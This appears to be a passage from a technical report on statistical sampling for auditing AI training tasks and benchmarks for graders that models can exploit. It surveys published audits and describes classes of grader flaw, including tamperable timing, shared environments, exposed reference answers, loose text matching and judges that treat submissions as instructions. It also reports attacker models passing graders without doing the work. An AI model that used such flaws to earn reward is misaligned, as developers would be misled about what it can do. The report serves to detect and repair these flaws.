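An auditor estimating a single overall flaw rate would probably see smaller gains, because all four replays compared two groups. Only 21% of the X-ray patients were under 40, so a random sample contains few of them, and a method can gain precision by labelling more of them. Ma and Candès note that their measure favours OPAL more strongly when the groups are more unequal in size. An auditor comparing unit-test tasks with the much smaller group of rubric-graded tasks could benefit in the same way.

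Poor predictions can cancel the benefit. In a simulation with two unequal groups, Ma and Candès trained the prediction model on only 200 examples. With those predictions, random labelling and the simpler uncertainty rule both gave wider intervals than ignoring the predictions. With about 2,000 labels, OPAL had an effective sample size of about 2,750, compared with 3,500 when given the true uncertainties. A risk score for training tasks may well rest on a few hundred past inspections, so the auditor should check that the score improves precision before relying on it.

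### Finding and estimating together in tax audits

None of the replays so far gave a rule credit for finding errors. Henderson and colleagues scored rules on both purposes, using tax returns that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had chosen at random for close examination between 2006 and 2014. Examiners had checked these returns almost line by line, so the researchers could treat the recorded corrections as the truth.

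In the replay, each rule chose 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. A model used 500 entries on the form to predict the underpaid tax on each return. Results arrived a year late, as they usually do in practice, so every rule chose at random for the first two years. The researchers repeated the replay on 20 subsets of the data.

Each year, their own rule, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

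1. Pass the predictions through a curve that keeps their order. A steep curve puts nearly all the weight on the highest predictions, and a flat one makes the weights nearly equal.
2. Group the returns into bins with similar weights.
3. Give each bin a selection probability proportional to its average weight, with an optional minimum.
4. Draw a bin with these probabilities, then a return at random within it, and repeat until the budget runs out.
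5. Weight each result by the inverse of the return's inclusion probability.

The steepness sets the balance between finding and estimating. The estimate is right on average at any setting.

The table shows the total underpaid tax that each rule found and how well it estimated the average underpayment. Bias is the average error over the repeated runs, and spread is the standard deviation of the error. Both are percentages of the true average.

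| Selection rule | Tax found ($ million) | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: highest predictions only | 43.6 | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% greedy, 10% random; estimate from the model | 41.3 | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Same selection; estimate from the random 10% only | 41.3 | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Bin sampling, setting with most tax found | 41.5 | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
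| Bin sampling, setting with smaller spread | 40.5 | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Random | 12.7 | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bin sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection and nearly as much as greedy selection. The differences in tax found among the five uneven rules are small enough to be chance. The second bin-sampling setting had 1.7 times the spread of a random sample, so it would need about 2.8 times as many audits to be equally precise. In the invented collection, tripling the number of finds raised the standard error by only 7%. Precision probably fell more in the tax data because underpayments vary so much in size. A large underpayment in a low-risk bin has a heavy weight and can distort the estimate, while an exploitable task always counts as 1 before weighting.

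Most of the extra tax came from finding larger underpayments rather than more of them. Greedy selection raised the share of audits that found at least $200 from 47% to 63%, but it more than tripled the total amount found. An auditor who selects training tasks by a score that reflects harm could see a similar pattern, finding only a few more exploits but ones that are more valuable to fix.

Different rules seem to do best on bias and on spread. Combining the two measures gives a typical error of about 10% for the mostly greedy rule with a model-based estimate, 15% for random selection, 19% for pure greed, and 25% to 31% for bin sampling. The mostly greedy rule would be the best choice in this replay if the only goal were an estimate close to the truth in a given year. Henderson and colleagues nevertheless consider model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees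 that their bias is small. The bias could be measured in this replay only because the true average was known. An auditor of a real collection would not know the true average, and so could not calculate how far off even a stable estimate was.

The model-based estimates were steadier partly because the model reused results from earlier years, whereas bin sampling estimated each year from that year's audits alone. Henderson and colleagues suggest a possible compromise, which is to use a model to reduce the spread of bin sampling's estimates. The prediction-corrected estimator would be one way to do this.

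Adding the random 10% cut the bias of the model's estimate by more than half. It also lowered the tax found by about 5%, but a drop of that size could be due to chance. The 60 random audits a year were far too few to give a precise estimate by themselves. A small random reserve can therefore be worth having as a check on a model, even when it is too small to replace the model.

### The score's objective and who gets inspected

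Selection rules that found more tax also chose people with higher incomes. Greedy selection and a rule that favours uncertain predictions both audited more taxpayers with incomes above $1 million, but the second rule did not find more tax. Henderson and colleagues attribute the second rule's choices to the model's larger errors at high incomes, which made those returns look worth exploring even if more data would not have improved the predictions. An auditor who favours tasks with uncertain scores could likewise use many inspections on tasks that are simply hard to judge.

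Changing the objective can move audits between groups even with the same data. Elzayn and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, studied why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often than others although it did not select by race. Among people claiming a credit for low-income workers, they traced much of the gap to prioritizing overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. Selecting the same number of claimants by total underreported tax would have lowered the audit rate for Black taxpayers.

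A risk score for training tasks is also fitted to a particular objective. Suppose a developer fits one to exploits found by an attacker that was good at defeating unit tests. Inspections would then go to tasks with unit tests, where the same attacker would find more exploits, and the results would appear to confirm the score. Known inclusion probabilities can keep the overall estimate valid, but groups with low scores would still get few inspections.

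### Rare, hidden and changing flaws

Errors were common in most of these studies. Nearly half of the randomly chosen tax returns needed a correction of at least $200, and even the safest strata in Morikawa and colleagues' yes/no tests had error rates of about 2%. Suppose instead that every flaw rate in the invented collection were a twentieth of its stated value, making the overall rate 0.39%. With 400 inspections, proportional allocation would find fewer than two exploitable tasks on average and have a standard error of 0.31 percentage points. The ideal Neyman division would lower this only to 0.27 points, still about 70% of the overall rate. Uneven sampling would help more with finding exploits, since putting all 400 inspections in D would find about ten.

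A replay also reveals the recorded answer every time, while a real inspection can miss an exploit. If inspectors missed half the exploits in stratum C, its flaw rate would appear to be 10%, not 20%. The overall estimate would fall by a percentage point, and Neyman allocation would give C fewer inspections because its tasks would seem to vary less. Tax examiners miss underpayments too. The IRS normally adjusts its estimates for this, but Henderson and colleagues left the adjustments out, and they note that examinations may miss more at high incomes. Their replay could therefore favour rules that choose returns on which examiners are better at finding underpayments.

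Finally, the items in a replay do not react to the sampling. A replay of old tax returns, for example, omits any change in what taxpayers report when they expect an audit. A model in training changes its attempts in response to reward, so it may concentrate on an exploit that was absent from the early attempts a developer used to set the risk scores. Fogliato and colleagues warn that Neyman allocation can be much less precise than proportional allocation when new data differ from the data behind the predictions. An auditor who receives a new type of task should therefore start with proportional allocation and wait for results before trusting the old scores.

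## Published audits of task collections: which tasks proved exploitable

An auditor using strata or risk scores needs some idea of which kinds of tasks tend to be exploitable. Published audits give some evidence, though most cover benchmarks, not private training tasks. How widely a result applies depends on how the auditors chose their tasks. Some attacked every task or a random sample, but OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a model often failed or that a filter had flagged, so its results apply only to those tasks.

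### Rates from random samples and whole benchmarks

Rajan attacked four benchmarks released in 2026. The attacking model usually tried each task twice, once with only the information a model normally receives and once after reading the tests. A passing attempt counted as an exploit only if it failed an extra test, or a corrected grader, that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Tasks attacked | Exploitable | Rate | 95% interval |
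|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Code changes, with unit tests | 100 of 642 | 23 | 23% | 16–32% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Code changes, with unit tests | 112 | 9 | 8.0% | 4–15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Results of command-line work | 62 | 2 | 3.2% | 1–11% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Scientific outputs | 67 | 1 | 1.5% | 0.3–8% |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual formula when few tasks prove exploitable. Only the first row comes from a sample, which Rajan stratified by repository. In the other three benchmarks, he attacked every task whose reference solution passed its own grader, so their rates have no sampling error. Their intervals matter only for applying the rates to other tasks built the same way.

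For SWE-Bench Pro V2, doubt about the verdicts is a bigger problem than sampling error. Another 35 of the 100 tasks accepted a submission that Rajan's checks could not confirm as right or wrong. If all of those were exploits, the rate would be 58%. Models also made every judgement that a submission was wrong, and no person checked those judgements.

The 23% rate is for tasks that had just been through 404 hours of expert repair, but most of that work corrected graders that rejected good solutions. Dan and colleagues classified only 34 of the original 731 tasks as having tests that leave part of the work unchecked. Their engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded 33 of these tasks and added one check to the last. An auditor should therefore find out which kind of error the repairs addressed before giving a repaired stratum a low risk score.

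These rates suggest that stratifying would help less here than in the invented collection. Suppose a developer trained on all 883 tasks in the four benchmarks, and Rajan's rates were exactly right. Stratifying by benchmark, with proportional allocation, would lower the variance of the estimated flaw rate by less than 5%. Inspecting only SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks would find 23 exploitable tasks per 100 inspections, compared with 18 for a random sample of all the tasks. In the invented collection, inspecting only the worst stratum found more than six times as many exploitable tasks as a random sample did.

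### Three counts of the same terminal tasks

Another public audit, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,860 terminal tasks, in which a model works through a command line to write a script, configure a service or train a small model. The tasks come from five collections. The largest is SETA, a set of 1,376 automatically generated tasks, and the other four belong to the Terminal-Bench family. Three models first made over 40,000 attempts to pass the graders without doing the work, and at least one attempt succeeded on 395 tasks. The researchers then made further attempts on those tasks and confirmed 331 of them as exploitable.

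Two later papers with several of the same authors give different totals for what appears to be the same audit, but both report the same 3,632 successful exploits.

| Paper | Tasks | Exploitable | In SETA | In the Terminal-Bench family | In Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench*, April 2026 | 1,860 | 331 | 241 | 90 | 14 |
| *Hardening Agent Benchmarks*, June 2026 | 1,968 | 323 | 238 | 85 | 13 |
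| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening*, October 2026 | 1,860 | 409 | 238 | 171 | 47 |

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, June 2026) reports that 16% of tasks were exploitable, while the October paper by Zeng and colleagues reports 22%. Part of the difference arises because the June paper's total of 1,968 tasks counts 108 twice, as they appear in two collections. Without the duplicates, the June rate is 17.4%.

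The rest of the rise comes from 86 more exploitable tasks, all in the Terminal-Bench family. Zeng and colleagues describe the audit in almost the same words as the June paper and give no reason for the increase. Looser confirmation of the original candidates cannot explain all of it, since 409 is more than the 395 candidates Bercovich and colleagues had put forward. Until someone publishes an explanation, auditors should plan with the whole range, from about 17% to 22%.

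The unexplained tasks also affect whether it is useful to stratify by source. By the June count, 17.3% of SETA tasks and 17.6% of the unique Terminal-Bench tasks were exploitable, so an auditor would gain nothing by separating them. By the October count, the rates are 17.3% and 35.3%, so an auditor would find about twice as many exploitable tasks per inspection in the Terminal-Bench family as in SETA. Even then, stratifying would lower the variance of the overall estimate by less than 4%.

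### One grader for many tasks

Each task in the terminal collections has its own tests, but the 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level share one grader. Each KernelBench task is to write a faster version of a program that runs on graphics processors. According to Zhong and colleagues, the grader compiles the program, checks the shape of its output, compares the numbers with those of a reference program, and measures the running time. The original timing code ran where a submission could interfere with it, so one exploit against the timer worked on every task.

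With ρ equal to 1, the design-effect formula implies that a hundred inspections of these tasks give only as much information about the rate of such flaws as one independent inspection. Zhong and colleagues therefore tested their repaired grader on only the first task.

Inspecting many tasks that share a grader can still reveal more of its flaws. The researchers ran a separate attacker and a separate repairing model on each task, and let the repairing models share their corrections. The final grader for the first task contained corrections from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself. The extra tasks help an auditor repair the grader because each one is another inspection of the same code, but they add almost nothing to an estimate of the flaw rate.

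The experiment by Zeng and colleagues offers a way to estimate how much exploitability comes from shared machinery and how much from individual tasks. They first moved each grader into a separate environment that submissions could not modify, then ran repeated rounds in which one model attacked the grader and another repaired it. The table gives the share of tasks on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found an exploit in three attempts without reading the grader's code.

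| Collection | Tasks | Original graders | After separation | After repeated repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | 53 | 98% | 8% | 0% |
| Terminal-Bench | 102 | 87% | 47% | 18% |
| SETA | 155 | 99% | 77% | 50% |

Separation alone made more than 90% of the exploitable KernelBench tasks safe from this attacker, about half of the Terminal-Bench tasks, and less than a quarter of the SETA tasks. When the same model could read the repaired graders, it still found exploits in most tasks of every collection, including 89% of those in KernelBench. None of the three groups is a random sample, and the researchers took the SETA tasks from those with a known exploit.

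### Classes of flaw

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for shared flaws directly. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding model to map how a benchmark scores its tasks, check for eight classes of flaw, and build a working exploit to confirm what it has found. The eight classes fall into four groups:

- **Poor separation.** The model and the grader share an environment, the grader trusts results that the model could have altered, or the model has permissions it does not need.
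- **Answers within reach.** The model can find the reference solution while it works.
- **Unsafe handling of submissions.** The grader runs submitted content as code, or a model acting as judge treats it as instructions.
- **Weak scoring.** The grader matches text too loosely, or its logic skips a check.

The researchers chose ten prominent benchmarks with 8,614 tasks in total and reported 219 flaws. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. On nine of the ten benchmarks, one simple exploit earned nearly full marks without solving any tasks. Poor separation was a main cause in six of the ten.

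These success rates are far higher than those from task-by-task audits of some of the same benchmarks. Rajan found exploits in 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older collection of 500 programming tasks, while BenchJack's exploit worked on almost all 500. Rajan's attacker looked for weak tests in individual tasks, while BenchJack looked for weaknesses in the system that runs the tests.

An auditor should therefore examine the shared system first and have it repaired before drawing a sample of tasks. If one flaw makes every task exploitable, all strata have the same flaw rate, and no division of inspections is better than another. A few checks also take little enough effort to run on the whole collection. Wang and colleagues recommend submitting an empty response to every task, since any task that gives it credit has a faulty grader. Dan and colleagues ran this check on SWE-Bench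 Pro V2, and no task gave the empty response credit. Rajan's 23 exploitable tasks come from that same collection, so a task can pass this check and still be exploitable.

Repairs also tended to last longer on benchmarks that separate the model from the grader. After one round of repairs, nearly all of BenchJack's original exploits failed, but a second search found new ones on most of the benchmarks. The four benchmarks that held up best had features such as strong separation and structured output, and three rounds of repairs brought the share of exploitable tasks in each below 10%. Where the model and the grader ran in the same process, new exploits kept bypassing the repairs.

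### Past exploits as a risk score

Zhong and colleagues report that similar exploits recur across terminal tasks and across collections, which is a reason to suspect tasks related to one with a known exploit. But they do not report how often such related tasks are exploitable, so an auditor cannot take a score directly from their results.

BenchJack found that most flaws affect either one task or all of them, which suggests that an auditor who finds an exploit should check whether it comes from shared code. Suppose that 17% of tasks in a collection are exploitable and that half of newly found exploits come from shared code. Before the check, a task related to the affected one has about a 58% chance of being exploitable. If the cause is shared code, that chance rises to 100%, and the related tasks need repair rather than inspection. If the cause is specific to the affected task, the chance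 falls to about 17%. Trying the same exploit on one or two related tasks would often show which case applies.

Which exploits an audit finds may also depend as much on the attacker as on the tasks. All the SETA tasks in Zeng and colleagues' experiment had a known exploit, whereas they chose the Terminal-Bench tasks because a weaker model could solve them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that had helped find the known exploits, succeeded on 91% of the SETA tasks and 37% of the Terminal-Bench tasks. For Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the earlier audit, the figures were 99% and 87%. The two groups of tasks differ in other ways too, but one would expect this pattern if past exploits mainly predict where the same attacker will succeed again.

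A single task can have several exploits. One SETA task asks for a working virtual display, and attackers passed its grader in three ways: by faking the installed software, the running process, or the program that reports the display's settings. Fixing one of these leaves the other two. Across Zeng and colleagues' three collections, Claude Opus 5 could initially exploit 295 tasks. After up to 15 rounds of repair, it could still exploit 94 of them (32%), all in SETA and Terminal-Bench. A task should therefore keep a raised risk score after its known exploit is fixed, especially if it has its own grader.

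### Auditing the tasks that models fail

Benchmark auditors often begin with the tasks that strong models fail, because a faulty grader may be the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes one such audit. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on each of the benchmark's 500 tasks and selected 138 that the model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each selected task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

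The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. This is a minimum because the audit did not cover 362 tasks. The rate for the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 16.4% to 88.8%.

An audit that selects tasks with low pass rates is also more likely to find graders that reject correct work than graders that accept incorrect work. Suppose a model produces correct work in 70% of its attempts at each of three tasks. The first task has a sound grader, so the pass rate is 70%. The second task's grader wrongly rejects three quarters of correct work, which lowers the pass rate to about 18%. The third task's grader wrongly accepts half of incorrect work, which raises the pass rate to 85%. An auditor who picks tasks with low pass rates will find the second task and overlook the exploitable third task.

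OpenAI's results fit this pattern. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the instruction did not mention, and in another 18.8% they checked for features it did not request. Both errors cause correct solutions to fail. Only 5.1% of the tasks, or seven, had other problems. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence that incorrect solutions could pass more than half of the reviewed tasks, but OpenAI mostly found tests that reject correct solutions.

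In Rajan's results from the same benchmark, a stronger attacker than the one in his main audit found exploits in 28 of the 49 tasks. On average, 134 published systems passed those 28 tasks 63.5% of the time and the other 21 tasks 25.7% of the time. Most of this gap exists because the attacker could not pass some tasks by any means, honest or not. When Rajan compared only tasks that the attacker could pass, the remaining difference between exploitable and other tasks was modest. An auditor looking for exploits should still avoid choosing tasks for their low pass rates, and a high pass rate may be a weak reason to look more closely.

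### Reviewing only flagged tasks

OpenAI ran an automatic filter over SWE-Bench Pro's instructions, tests and model attempts, and it flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. A review assisted by AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate review by engineers judged 249 so. The filter produced few false positives, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task.

OpenAI counted the 445 unflagged tasks as sound when it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, although neither review examined those tasks. If the engineers' 249 verdicts are right, the true rate lies between 34.1% and 94.9%. A small random sample from the 445 would have narrowed this range considerably. Sampling 45 of them, with five engineers per task, would have added 225 reviews to the 1,430 that OpenAI commissioned, an increase of about 16%.

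| Broken tasks in a random sample of 45 | Estimated rate for all 731 tasks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| No sample taken | None possible | 34–95% (bounds) |
| 0 | 34% | 34–38% |
| 5 | 41% | 37–48% |

Later work on the same benchmark suggests what such a sample might have shown. Dan and colleagues ran automatic audits that flagged 200 tasks, then reviewed the whole collection and edited 323 of the 531 tasks that the audits had not flagged. Most of these edits were technical changes to grading files, but in at least 84 tasks (16% of the 531) they corrected an instruction that had left something out or contradicted the tests. A random sample of 45 of the 531 tasks would have included about seven with such errors.

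The results from Dan and colleagues do not show how many broken tasks OpenAI's filter missed. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 tasks, so at least 194 were not among the 286 that OpenAI flagged. But 223 of the 480 needed only changes to grading files, and OpenAI might not have counted those tasks as broken. The other 257 could all have been among the tasks it flagged.

The count of exploitable tasks is even less certain. OpenAI's engineers chose thin tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (30 tasks) in the agent review, the largest disagreement between the two reviews. Rajan's sample implies about 148 exploitable tasks in the repaired version, which has 89 fewer tasks. Some of these tasks may have been in the part that OpenAI did not review. Reviewers who read a grader may also miss weaknesses that an attacker finds by trying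 to pass it.

### How auditors have divided their inspections

No published audit of training tasks appears to have used Neyman allocation or drawn tasks with known, risk-weighted probabilities, though companies may have done so internally. The evidence for these methods therefore comes from theory and other fields, and no one has measured how much they improve audits of training tasks.

A few audits come close to risk-weighted sampling. Bercovich and colleagues made extra attempts only on tasks where an attack had already succeeded. This was an efficient way to confirm exploits and remove false alarms, but it could not find exploits that the first attempts had missed in the other 1,465 tasks. Rajan chose 22 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, mostly because their tests covered few of the instruction's requirements. He checked solutions that had passed and found wrong ones on two of the 22 tasks.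 This result cannot be generalized to the rest of the benchmark because the inclusion probabilities are unknown, and without a comparison group it cannot show that thin tests made wrong solutions more likely to pass.

Rajan also computes a quality score for each task from several measures, including how often exploits pass. The score helps decide which tasks to repair, but an auditor could not use it to choose which tasks to attack, because computing it requires attack results. The 11 tasks selected for repair using the score included only 8 of the 11 that proved exploitable.

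### Which features have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports sampling by shared grading code. KernelBench and BenchJack both show that one flaw can affect every task that uses the same grader, and an auditor can identify shared code before inspecting anything. The evidence is nearly as strong for sampling by whether a submission can tamper with the grader, so this should also be a candidate feature. Past exploits have some support, but they may reflect the attacker that found them.

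The evidence that exploit rates depend on grader type is mixed. Rajan's rates fall from 23% for one collection with unit tests to 1.5% for scientific outputs, but DeepSWE also uses unit tests and its rate is only 8%. The gap between the two unit-test collections is too large to be chance, while the gap between DeepSWE and the terminal tasks could be chance. Who built a collection, and how carefully, may matter as much as the type of grader.

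The audit method can also change which type of task looks safest. Rajan's scientific graders resisted nearly all attacks, including a longer attempt by an agent that failed on all 61 tasks it finished. He then took correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, damaged them in known ways, and submitted them. Five of the 40 graders (12.5%), none of which the attacks had exposed, accepted clearly wrong results. Some allowed too much numerical error, and one read only a small part of the output.

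The evidence is even thinner for two of the grader types in the invented collection. Timed tasks have the highest published exploit rate, since almost every KernelBench task was exploitable at first, but those tasks all share one grader, so they amount to a single case. None of these audits gives a separate rate for tasks that a model grades against a rubric. BenchJack's set includes one benchmark that partly relies on a model as judge, WebArena, but its main flaws were exposed answers and loose text matching.

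It is unclear whether a task's source predicts whether it is exploitable. The two counts of the terminal tasks lead to different conclusions. In Rajan's sample from SWE-bench Verified, the rates were about the same for both repositories, with 5 of 22 tasks exploitable in one and 6 of 27 in the other.

Grader complexity is a plausible but so far untested predictor of flaws, because these audits do not compare flaw rates by the amount of grading code. The share of the instruction's requirements that a grader checks may be a better predictor, since both the wrong solutions on Terminal-Bench 2 and the scientific grader that read little of the output involve missing checks. An auditor could test this by recording that share for every task before inspection and comparing flaw rates afterwards. These audits also provide no evidence on reward size or episode share, because their attacks took place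 outside any training run.

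## Repeated inspections of the same tasks: how many exploits are missed

Real inspections miss some exploits, but the calculations so far assume perfect inspections. Sensitivity is the chance that an inspection of an exploitable task finds an exploit, and specificity is the chance that an inspection of a sound task raises no false alarm. Nobody can measure sensitivity directly on a real collection, because nobody has a complete list of its exploits, but attacking the same tasks several times gives an upper bound.

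### Repeated attacks on 49 programming tasks

Rajan attacked the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger model, found them in 28, 29 and 28 tasks in three runs with the same prompt. Across the three runs, it found exploits in 35 different tasks.

At least 35 of the 49 tasks are therefore exploitable, if any difference in behaviour from the reference solution counts. Sonnet 4 found 11 of them, so its sensitivity was at most 31%. Sonnet 5.5's best run found 29, for a sensitivity of at most 83%. The true figures are lower if there are exploitable tasks that no run found. An auditor using only Sonnet 4 would have reported a flaw rate of 22%, when the true rate was at least 71%.

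The table adds Rajan's stricter count, which includes only differences on an input the task description states.

| Attacker | Exploitable, any difference | Exploitable, difference on a stated input |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference solution | 11 | 4 |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown the same part | 28, 29, 28 | 12, 11, 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5, not shown it | 14, 18, 15 | 5, 7, 3 |

Under the stricter definition, the flaw rate is 8% for Sonnet 4 and averages 22% for Sonnet 5.5. One run found 12 tasks that meet this definition, so Sonnet 4 found at most a third of such tasks. The flaw rate depends heavily on the definition, but Sonnet 5.5, the stronger attacker, finds about 2.6 times as many exploitable tasks as Sonnet 4 under either definition.

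Sonnet 5.5 found no exploit in 14 of the tasks. It passed four of them, but only with submissions that behaved like the reference solution, and it never passed the other ten. It may have found no exploit in those ten only because they were too hard for it.

### How the attacker and its information change the result

Zeng and colleagues compared three attackers on the same 102 Terminal-Bench tasks before repairing the graders. Each attacker made three attempts per task under each of three conditions: with only the task and its environment, with added hints about publicly known exploits, and with access to the grader's code. The table gives the share of tasks exploited at least once, with the share of successful attempts in brackets.

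| Attacker | Task only | With hints | With the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% (23%) | 46% (23%) | 95% (83%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% (44%) | 99% (88%) | 98% (82%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 87% (70%) | 100% (95%) | 100% (99%) |

Claude Opus 5 exploited all 102 tasks when it could read the graders, so every task in the set is exploitable. The first figure in each cell is therefore the attacker's sensitivity over three attempts, if the model judging the attempts was right. Letting Gemini read the graders raised its sensitivity from 37% to 95%, a larger gain than replacing Gemini with Claude Opus 5 produced.

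Zhong and colleagues saw the same effect on a single KernelBench task. Attackers that could read the grader found one exploit twice, while 49 attempts without that access never found it. A model in training normally can't read the grader either, but it may attempt a task far more than 49 times. An auditor should therefore not discount exploits that are hard to find without the grader's code.

### False alarms and unrecognized exploits

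Sonnet 4 at first seemed to have exploited 14 of Rajan's 49 tasks, but on three of them its only passing submissions were the correct fix. Comparing submissions with the reference solution lowered the measured flaw rate from 29% to 22%.

All of these attackers were instructed to cheat, but they sometimes solved the task honestly instead. How often they did so depended on the attacker and what it knew. When Sonnet 5.5 saw part of the reference solution, only 6 of its 141 passing submissions matched that solution, compared with 28 of 91 when it saw none of it. In the audit by Bercovich and colleagues, a judge classed 48% of Claude Opus 4.6's rewarded attempts as honest solutions, but only 2.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

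A judge can also mistake an exploit for honest work. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* tested models on 517 recorded attempts with human-verified labels. The best model detected 63% of the exploits when it compared several attempts and 45% when it judged each attempt alone. If an attacker finds an exploit in 80% of exploitable tasks and the judge recognizes 63% of those, the whole inspection has a sensitivity of only about 50%.

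Judges miss more exploits when they have less information. Bercovich and colleagues set a judge's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. The judge caught 82% of exploits when it could read the attacker's reasoning, but 44% when it saw only the actions and their results.

Zhong and colleagues manually checked 49 environments where their judge had found an exploit, and confirmed the exploit in all 49. Even if these were a random sample, the rule of three would allow a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%. They were the first 49 rather than a random sample, and checking them could not reveal exploits that the judge had dismissed.

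### Correcting the observed rate

If the auditor knows the sensitivity and specificity, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true flaw rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. Let θ be the true flaw rate, s the sensitivity and t the specificity. Inspections flag a share s of the exploitable tasks and a share 1 − t of the sound ones, so

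observed rate = sθ + (1 − t)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

The adjustment is exact when both error rates are known, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes. Suppose every inspection in the invented collection has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Stratum | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7.3% |
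| B | 1% | 5.5% |
| C | 20% | 14.0% |
| D | 50% | 27.5% |
| Whole collection | 7.75% | 8.5% |

The overall rate is nearly right, but only because false alarms in A and B happen to offset missed exploits in C and D. With these error rates, inspections overstate flaw rates below about 9% and understate those above it. The errors also distort Neyman allocation, which would give B 84 of 400 inspections based on the observed rates, when B should get 45.

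In stratum C, the correction gives (0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.45, or 20%, which is the correct rate. But dividing by 0.45 also magnifies the random error. A simple random sample of 400 tasks has a standard error of 1.34 percentage points with perfect inspections and 3.1 points after this correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when inspections are little better than guessing.

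Checking every reported exploit is better than correcting for false alarms. The 400 inspections would flag about 34 tasks, few enough for an expert to examine. Once the expert removes the false alarms, the specificity is 1, the formula becomes the observed rate divided by s, and the standard error falls to 1.9 points. Missed exploits are harder to handle because they are somewhere among the other 366 tasks.

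### Where the correction fails

The error rates are never known exactly, and small mistakes in them matter most when flaws are rare. In stratum B, where inspections flag 5.5% of tasks, taking the specificity to be 0.96 instead of 0.95 gives a flaw rate of 3.2%, and taking it to be 0.94 gives −1.2%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an estimate of specificity from three labelled items pushed three of four corrected rates below zero. Setting negative results to zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does, removes the impossible values but doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

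The margin of error should therefore include the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) did this for the difference between two rates, the interval ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, too wide to show which rate was higher.

If inspections find nothing, no correction can recover the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a model judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. The auditor can still set an upper limit on the rate. If n inspections with sensitivity s find nothing, the rule of three, adjusted for sensitivity, gives a limit of 3/(ns). If forty inspections of stratum B find nothing, the upper limit on its flaw rate is about 7.5% if inspections catch every exploit, but 15% if they miss half.

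The sensitivity and the observed rate must also use the same unit. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of its attempts on the Terminal-Bench tasks but exploited 87% of the tasks within three attempts. An auditor who gives each task three attempts has to divide the observed rate by 0.87. Dividing by 0.70 would overstate the flaw rate by about a quarter.

Weighting by inclusion probabilities does not correct for missed exploits. Moya and colleagues prove that a weighted estimate based on audits of some of a model's attempts is right on average, but they exclude systematic errors and assume that each audit gives the correct verdict. A weighted sample of tasks has the same limitation.

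### Unequal sensitivity

It is often unrealistic to assume a single sensitivity for the whole collection. Without hints or the grader's code, Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 89% of Zeng and colleagues' KernelBench tasks and 37% of their Terminal-Bench tasks, although every task in both sets was exploitable. Someone relying on these rates would wrongly conclude that the Terminal-Bench tasks were much safer.

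This can misdirect later inspections. Take two strata of equal size, both with a true flaw rate of 20%, where inspections have sensitivities of 0.8 and 0.3 and raise no false alarms. The observed rates are 16% and 6%. Neyman allocation would then divide the inspections in the ratio of the apparent standard deviations:

√(0.16 × 0.84) : √(0.06 × 0.94) = 0.37 : 0.24

The first stratum gets about 1.5 times as many inspections as the second, even though the two are equally flawed and equally varied. If inspections were perfect, both strata would get the same number. The uncorrected estimate for the two strata together is 11%, which is wrong, and more inspections of the same quality would only make the auditor more confident in it.

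An auditor who knows the sensitivities should instead assign more inspections to the second stratum. Correcting the observed rates means dividing by 0.8 in the first stratum and by 0.3 in the second, which magnifies random error more in the second. The numbers of inspections should be proportional to 0.37/0.8 and 0.24/0.3, a ratio of about 1 to 1.7.

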